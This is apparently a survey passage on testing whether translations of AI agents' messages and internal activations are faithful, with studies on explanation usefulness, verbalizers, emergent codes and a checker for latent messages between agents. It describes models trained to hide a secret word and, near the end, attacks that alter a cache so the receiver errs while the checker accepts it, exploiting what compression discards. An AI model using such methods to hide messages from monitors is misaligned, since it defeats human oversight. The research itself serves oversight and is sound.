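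Of five kinds of explanation, only two gave clear improvements. LIME, which lists the features of an input that influenced the decision and gives each a weight, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 points, from an average of 71%. Showing a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points, from an average of 63%. The samples were small, so the study may have missed effects from some of the other methods. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) mentions an earlier study of a model that answered questions about pictures. In that study, showing people which parts of the picture had mattered did not help them predict the model's answers.

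*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested language models' English explanations, which are closer to translations. GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually accurate, but it misled readers about what GPT-4 would say.

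The researchers measured how often the model's answer to a related question matched the answer people inferred from its explanation. For yes-or-no questions, the two matched about 80% of the time. The researchers counted only questions for which the explanation implied an answer, a little over half of those they generated. To check the method, they also made a model justify the answer it had rejected. The match rate fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations.

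Chen and colleagues did not ask people to predict without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), again compared predictions made with and without an explanation. In that paper, a predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new question. It then predicts again with the explanation added, so any improvement can be attributed to the explanation.

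*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied such a comparison to NLAs. The researchers searched real conversations for odd behaviour by language models and changed the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

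They turned these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because an investigating model had chosen each edit to test. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In another condition, it could also make up to five requests for NLA descriptions of the activations, each covering up to 32 positions.

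The NLA descriptions did not improve the predictor's answers for either of the two models tested, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. Two other methods for reading activations didn't help either, and the results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The descriptions did change the predictor's answers, but they misled it or left out what it needed often enough to offset the cases where they helped.

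The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing that the edit would change, but they hardly ever connected the two. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a model judge found an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6% of cases. For example, a description that mentions input names and a wrong range doesn't tell a reader that changing the names would fix the range. A translated message could have the same problem if it listed a closed bridge and a late delivery without conveying whether the agent would wait for the bridge to open.

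An accurate translation can still fail this test. The activation may represent the input names but not their effect on the answer, in which case a faithful description would leave the effect out. The predictor also had the whole conversation, so the description could help only if it added something to that. This comparison is relevant for a supervisor who already has a log of the agents' actions, but to judge faithfulness it is more useful to add a condition in which the reader has only the translation.

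### Readers who guess well or feel too sure

Readers bring their own knowledge to all of these tasks. Someone who knows how delivery agents usually behave can predict that one will avoid a closed bridge, whatever the translation contains. An experimenter can measure the effect of this knowledge by asking some readers to answer without a translation and others with a translation of a different message. It also helps to include many cases where the agent does something unexpected, following Hase and Bansal.

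Readers are poor judges of whether a text has helped them. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and higher ratings were not associated with better predictions. A combination of several explanations received some of the highest ratings but had no clear effect on the students' accuracy. Chen and colleagues likewise found no relation between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it predicted the model's answers.

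In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how confident 28 people were when predicting GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

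Some participants were right at first but changed their minds because of a persuasive detail. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a participant concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Explanations helped most when they included a rule that applied directly to the new question.

Fluent translations of agents' messages may have the same effect on supervisors. Asking people only whether they understood a translation, or whether it seemed trustworthy, would not reveal this effect. Experimenters can record each reader's confidence and compare it with how often the reader is right, with and without the translation.

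### Models in place of human readers

Testing people is slow and expensive, so most recent experiments use language models as readers. Chen and colleagues' study offers some support for this. On a set of factual questions, GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people and 0.504 between people. But 0.504 is only moderate agreement, and an older model, GPT-3, reached just 0.339. The annotators also had to pass an exam and follow strict rules about what an explanation implies, so their judgements may have been more like a model's than an ordinary reader's would be.

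Hong and Roth found a weaker match between model and human readers. Their model judge made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations also seemed to help models far more than people, raising accuracy by around 15 points for a strong model judge and 30 for a weak one, but only 2 for people. The comparison is rough, because the models judged a larger set of explanations and could apparently decline to make a prediction. Even so, testing only models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

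GPT-4o also did better than people with the flags, picking the right one from the obscure code 53% of the time, compared with 31% for people. The sender was also GPT-4o, and Carmeli and colleagues found that models similar to the one that invented a code understood it better than other models did. A reader related to the translator might therefore understand wording that would confuse a person. Using a model from another family, as Denamganaï did for the main judge, reduces this risk but doesn't make the model read like a person. A small test with people on the same translations would show whether the model's scores are a reasonable guide to how well people understand them.

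Sometimes the test needs a more expert reader. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of how it works, but hardly anyone could use them to predict its answers. A faithful translation can also be hard to use, though to a lesser degree. Suppose a coding agent's message means "Force-push the branch after the rebase." A programmer would know that this could overwrite a colleague's work, but a manager might not. The manager's failure to predict the damage would not make the translation wrong. To check whether the reader lacks the necessary background, an experimenter can give the same reader an ordinary English message with the same content. If the reader fails on that too, the translation needs a glossary or a more expert reader, and simplifying it could remove something important.

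### Questions with answers that someone can check

Translation between human languages can be tested more directly. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic speech translation from English to Portuguese in 1,738 exchanges. A sender recorded a request, such as a description of symptoms for a pharmacist. A Portuguese-speaking receiver read the translation and answered up to ten questions about its main facts. A bilingual checker then marked the answers and gave the translation an overall score from 0 to 100.

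The senders, who could not read the translation, rated their satisfaction with it, their trust in it and their willingness to use it on a five-point scale, first without any help and then after seeing the checker's results. On average, ratings fell by about 0.2 points among the two groups of American speakers and 0.4 points among Hindi speakers, whose requests were translated less accurately.

The share of questions answered correctly had a correlation of 0.63 with the final ratings, compared with 0.56 for the checker's overall score and 0.42 to 0.49 for automatic quality scores. The difference was larger among the best translations. Once a translation is mostly good, its usefulness seems to depend on whether particular names, quantities and dates came through, and questions test these one at a time. Before giving their final ratings, the senders saw how many questions the receiver got right,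 which may have strengthened the correlation. But they also saw the checker's overall score, which predicted their ratings less well.

Questions about specific facts would suit agents' messages too, especially those that contain instructions or warnings. But the answers are hard to mark, because nobody can read an emergent code or a latent message the way a bilingual checker reads a source text. An experimenter who controls what the sender sees can instead write questions about the sender's situation and mark the answers against the facts of that situation. A correct answer then shows that the translation gave the reader a true fact about the situation, but not that the message contained that fact.

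## Does the translation report the message or only the situation?

A translation can state a true fact about the sender's situation that the message didn't convey. Suppose a delivery agent sends only "Take the south bridge," and the translator writes "The north bridge is flooded, so take the south bridge." The translator may have seen the sender's weather report, or guessed because that bridge often floods. Even if the bridge is flooded, the translation is unfaithful, because a supervisor would think the sender told the receiver about the flood.

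Asking a reader about the north bridge would not expose this error, and the other two tests can also miss it. In a swap test, the receiver would still take the south bridge. In a round-trip test, facts about the situation alone can raise the score, as the last few words of the text did for Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor.

### Scoring translated codes against captions

Levy and colleagues translated the codes from their picture game without pairing any message with an English sentence. They trained the translator in three steps:

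1. A language model learned English from a large collection of text.
2. It continued training on recorded messages and, separately, on captions of photographs, so that it represented both languages in the same internal space.
3. It practised translating from each language into the other and back, and restoring damaged sentences.

Nothing in this training links a message to its own photograph, so the translator could in principle turn every message about a giraffe into a caption about a cow. Scoring the translations against each photograph's captions checks for mistakes like this. The researchers ran four versions of the game, which differed in how they chose the nine wrong photographs:

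| Wrong photographs | Receiver picks the right one of ten | BLEU score of translations |
|---|---|---|
| Same category, such as other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| Same broad group, such as other animals | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| Nine different categories | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| Any, with untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 |

These BLEU scores are low, but the same method scored only 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English. Levy and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The best group of translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of the untrained agents' messages.

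The translator saw only the messages, so the messages must carry some information related to what the captions describe. The comparison with untrained agents probably exaggerates how much, because the translations of those agents' messages were probably not fluent captions. None of their wording seems to have come from the training captions. A harder baseline would be a fluent translation of a message about a different photograph.

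The same-category game shows why agreement with a caption is weak evidence about a message's content. If all ten photographs show giraffes, the word "giraffe" cannot help the receiver choose among them. The receiver still chose correctly 70.5% of the time, so the messages must have conveyed something else, which Levy and colleagues suspect was camera angle, background or object size. Yet a translation that mentions a giraffe matches the captions, and the translations for this game scored higher than those for the game with random photographs. Some translations also added objects that were not in the picture, such as "and a mouse", which the researchers attribute to the translator having learned how long captions usually are.

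Earlier experiments give more reason to doubt that such codes name objects. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained pairs of agents on photographs of 463 kinds of object. Both agents saw the same two photographs, and the sender sent one symbol to indicate the target. The researchers then replaced the photographs with random numbers, which depict nothing. The agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should encourage the agents to communicate about the objects themselves. Agents trained on that version succeeded with random numbers 87% of the time.

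The agents' internal representations had come to closely resemble each other but not the input representations. Two photographs of avocados had similar input representations, but the sender represented them as dissimilar, and it represented a cabin and a telephone almost identically. When the researchers switched which of two random inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The symbols therefore seem to compare the two inputs, as "the brighter one" does, rather than name what either image shows. A translator could learn that a symbol often goes with avocados, but translating it as "an avocado" would misreport the message. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents could win with something like a hash code, a short label computed from the pixels that distinguishes images without describing them.

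A message may also carry much less information than a caption. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) reports a game in which two agents saw a scene from different viewpoints and settled on eight messages, which mainly described colour. With only eight messages to choose from, each could carry at most three bits. Suppose 70% of the red objects in such a game were balls. A translator could write "a red ball" for every message that meant "red" and be right about the ball 70% of the time, although the message contained nothing about shape.

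An earlier method encourages the translator even more directly to describe the situation instead of the message. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, trained translators on pairs of an agent's message and a human caption for the same photograph. This rewards a translator for producing whatever people usually write about such photographs, whether or not the message conveyed it.

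Yao and colleagues used the results to predict quickly whether practising on an agent's code would help a language model learn a human language from limited text, not to judge faithfulness. Across 200 versions of their agents' codes, the translation score's correlation with this benefit was 0.757 for Romanian and 0.829 for Hebrew. The receiver's accuracy in the picture game correlated less strongly, at 0.672 and 0.737. A code can therefore resemble captions closely enough to be useful practice without any particular translation being right.

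Levy and colleagues propose that future work use a more direct test: translate a message into English and back into the code, then use the receiver's response to evaluate the result. This would combine a round trip with a swap, but it would still need the safeguards against private codes.

### Matching a translator without reading the activation

A translator built on a language model has far more knowledge than one trained only on captions. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such translators need the activations at all. They call information "privileged" if someone can get it from a model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

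The experiments tested two methods of translating activations. Patchscopes inserts one activation from the target model into a prompt in a second model, the verbalizer, and needs no training when the two are copies of the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of every token in the text. The target read text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer had to give a related fact, such as the country's currency. The questions covered six categories, including athletes' sports and the constellations of stars.

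For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without any activations. The share of correct answers, averaged over the six categories, was:

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The model given only the text matched or beat both methods on average, though LIT did better in a few categories. On Llama 3, for example, LIT named the athlete's sport 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the text-only model. Someone who saw only LIT's average of 0.64 might conclude that it was reading the target's knowledge, but a copy of the model could get the same score from the text.

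LIT did not receive the text but may have been able to recover it. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, again without activations. Llama 3 averaged 0.64 over the six categories, the same as LIT.

Even a single activation contained enough information to rebuild some of the text. Answers based on text rebuilt from one activation averaged 0.31. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 when the researchers gave it many attempts at each question, inserting the activation at every layer of the verbalizer and accepting a correct answer from any of them. With only one layer, it averaged about 0.10.

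This experiment shows that a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and then working out the answer itself. It doesn't prove that LIT works this way, but if a verbalizer can pass a test with or without this strategy, passing doesn't show whether it used the strategy.

The same problem can arise with latent messages. Suppose a sender has to multiply 17 by 24, gets 398 by mistake and passes its key-value cache to another agent. The cache includes both the question and the sender's work. A capable translator could recover the question, multiply correctly and report that the sender's answer is 408. The translation would then hide the error that a supervisor most needs to see.

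### When the translator and the sender know different things

Li and colleagues next gave the target facts that the verbalizer did not have. They invented people, assigned each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and trained the target on made-up biographies and interviews. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the person's name. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the people and the facts were fantasy.

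With stereotypical facts, LIT named the right country for 72% of people. A text-only model that had never seen the biographies got 36% right by guessing from the names, though its longer answers may have lowered its score. With shuffled facts, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its verbalizer was still more likely to give the stereotypical answer than the one the target had learned. With fantasy facts, neither LIT nor Patchscopes gave any correct answers about the six attributes, although the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned these facts.

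A score of zero could also mean that the facts were hard to find in the activations. In a larger fantasy set with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Even then, a faithful translator should leave the fact out or express uncertainty. The stereotypical answers are harder to excuse, because they came from the verbalizer and contradicted the information the target had.

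The researchers also reversed the situation by training the verbalizer on the fantasy facts and leaving the target without them. A faithful translator should have found nothing to report, but LIT gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes 37%. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%. These scores include some lucky guesses, and the two tests may have used different people, but there is no sign that the verbalizers did better when the target had the knowledge they were supposed to report.

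Li and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters and mostly tested factual questions, so larger verbalizers might behave differently. A larger model would also contain more knowledge of its own, which could make the problem worse.

### The same text, with different hidden words

If an experimenter keeps the visible text fixed and changes only something hidden, the text can't explain any change in the translation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* to test the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. They used three altered copies of each model, each trained to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models.

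Four of the prompts asked for the secret without containing any of the three words, so the three copies of a model read the same text. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would describe it the same way for all three, and it could not use its own knowledge to work out which word each copy was hiding.

The descriptions differed. At the positions where the three copies had read the same text, they named the words this often:

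| Original model | Word the copy was hiding | Word another copy was hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The hidden word must have reached the descriptions through the activations, so the objection that verbalizers can only repeat the input doesn't hold, at least for these NLAs and this kind of secret. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who tested Patchscopes and LIT rather than NLAs and mostly used factual questions.

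The comparison supports the descriptions' mention of the hidden word, "moon", but not the rest of their content. One prompt asked for the secret word in a one-word reply. At one position in that prompt, the three descriptions for Gemma-3-12B mentioned the moon, a ship, and snow and ice, but presented them as subjects of quizzes or word puzzles, with lists of trivia that the prompt didn't contain. A reader who already suspected that the model was hiding "moon" would find the descriptions useful, but other readers might think the user had sent a quiz about astronomy.

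### Checking a message against a public statement

In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to messages between agents. Two copies of Qwen3-4B worked on synthetic tasks. Both saw the public part of each task, but only the sender saw a private record containing a fact about one of several teams. The sender passed its key-value cache to the receiver and published a commitment such as "choose Route 2". The commitment and the public rules together implied what the private record should contain.

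The researchers created two versions of each task that differed only in the private fact. They then paired the commitment from one version with the cache from the other to test whether a checker would detect the mismatch. Changing the private fact shifted the probability of the receiver's answer by 13.8 percentage points, so the message contained something the receiver used.

Their checker, the Calibrated Latent Reader, does not write English. It is a small neural network that chooses between possible answers to a question about the message. The check works as follows:

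1. A program works out, from the commitment and the public rules, the expected answers to 16 factual questions.
2. The reader looks at a compressed version of the cache and gives each expected answer a probability.
3. The program averages the logarithms of these probabilities and raises an alarm if the result is too low.

The researchers scored 1,000 genuine messages and set the threshold at the 50th-lowest score. New genuine messages from the same kind of task should then cause false alarms at most 5% of the time. In the test, the false-alarm rate was 5.07%.

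| Checker | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|
| Reader with 16 questions | 93.1% |
| Reader with 4 questions | 72.8% |
| Reader with 1 question | 28.7% |
| Reader with 16 questions but no message | 4.3% |
| Public text only | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained to tell the two kinds of message apart | 4.9% |

The controls without the message show that the reader could not have succeeded by guessing from the public information. The classifier failed because a substituted cache is an ordinary message from a slightly different task, so it looks wrong only when compared with the commitment. The reader also did no better than chance when asked directly whether the message supported the commitment. It had to answer the factual questions one by one to succeed.

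A simpler probe detected 97.9% of substitutions with the same questions, so the success doesn't depend on this particular reader. An experimenter could check an English translation in a similar way by comparing the facts it states with those a reader finds in the cache.

The result is about the facts in the cache, not what the sender concluded from them. The reader identified the team 99.9% of the time from the part of the cache covering the private record, but only 2.5% of the time when the researchers removed that part, so it was recovering something the sender had read. Wang and colleagues note that a message can agree with the commitment even when the sender's final answer is wrong.

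The tasks were also artificial. The researchers tried HiddenBench, a set of more varied tasks in which agents hold different pieces of information, but it provided only six independent groups of test cases. They use it to check that the format works, not to measure detection.

### What compression hides from the checker

A full cache is too large for the reader, so the researchers keep 4 of its 36 layers, average the vectors within each section of text and reduce the result to 512 numbers per section. Write m for the message, f for this compression and δ for a change to the message. The compression is linear, so

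f(m + δ) = f(m) + f(δ)

If f(δ) is zero, the compressed message stays the same, and so do all the reader's answers. Suppose a section contains the numbers 3 and 5, and the reader sees only their average, 4. Someone could change the numbers to 1 and 7 without affecting the average. The receiver gets both numbers, so it might act differently.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the checker with full knowledge of how it worked. They looked for small changes to a cache that would make the receiver give a chosen wrong answer while the checker accepted the message. With changes no larger than 1% of the cache's size, about 70% of the attacks succeeded. Using 64 questions or reading every layer hardly helped the checker. When the attacks changed only information that the averaging removes, checking the receiver's internal state instead of the message reduced the success rate from 69% to 58%.

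An ordinary sender has no particular reason to hide its content from a checker, so the 93.1% figure may be a fair guide to accidental mismatches in tasks like these, but it provides little evidence about a sender that is trying to avoid detection.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

The experiments with hidden words and private records suggest that, in general, translations should be tested on pairs of cases that differ only in one fact the message should convey and share everything else the translator could guess from. The translator then has to pick up that fact to tell the two cases apart. A mismatched message from another episode is a weaker test because it differs in many ways, so the translator can tell it apart by its general subject.

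Suppose two delivery agents share a map and a forecast of heavy rain in the north. Only the sender has a report of which bridge is closed, and in past records it was the north bridge 80% of the time. An experimenter compares three translators:

- The first ignores the message and always writes "The north bridge is closed."
- The second reports half of the messages correctly and writes "north" for the rest.
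- The third is right about 90% of messages, whichever bridge is closed.

The experimenter first tests the translators on past records. For the paired test, the experimenter writes two reports for each situation, one with the north bridge closed and one with the south bridge closed, and runs the sender on both. A translator passes a pair only if it translates both messages correctly.

| Translator | Correct on past records | Correct on paired messages | Pairs with both correct |
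|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "north" | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Reports half, writes "north" for the rest | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Right about 90% of messages | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The second and third translators look equally good on past records, but the second does well there only because the north bridge is usually the one that closes. The pairs can be used to tell them apart, because the forecast is the same for both messages and is misleading for one of them. The 81% figure is based on the assumption that the third translator's errors are independent.

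The same pairs work for all three tests. In a swap test, the receiver should avoid the north bridge after one translation and the south bridge after the other. In a round-trip test, the message rebuilt from each translation should be closer to its own original than to the other message in the pair. In a reader test, a reader who sees only the translation should be able to tell which report the sender had.

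For an emergent code, the experimenter can edit the photograph and see whether the message changes. If replacing the giraffe with a cow of the same size and colouring leaves the message unchanged, the message did not distinguish the two animals, and a translation that mentions a giraffe has added information. If brightening the background changes the message, a faithful translation should change too, even though a typical caption would stay the same.

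A translator can fail on a pair without being unfaithful if the sender left the fact out of its message. Before counting the failure against the translator, the experimenter should check that the receiver acts differently on the two original messages, or that a probe can tell them apart. If the receiver acts the same on both and the probe can't tell them apart, a faithful translation doesn't mention which bridge is closed.

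Changing the sender's report can also change more than the fact in question. A sender that learns the south bridge is closed might choose a new route and warn of a delay. The translations should then differ in those details too, so the experimenter has to decide in advance which differences to expect. Any other difference, such as a new claim about the parcel, is a possible false addition.

Pairs of reports are less useful when the message includes a copy of what the sender read, as a key-value cache does. The translator could repeat the report from the cache without conveying what the sender decided. To test for this, the experimenter can keep the report the same and compare runs in which the sender reached different decisions, perhaps because it chose its words partly at random. In the multiplication example, one run might end with 398 and another with 408. If the translator reports 408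 both times, it is calculating the answer itself instead of translating the sender's answer.
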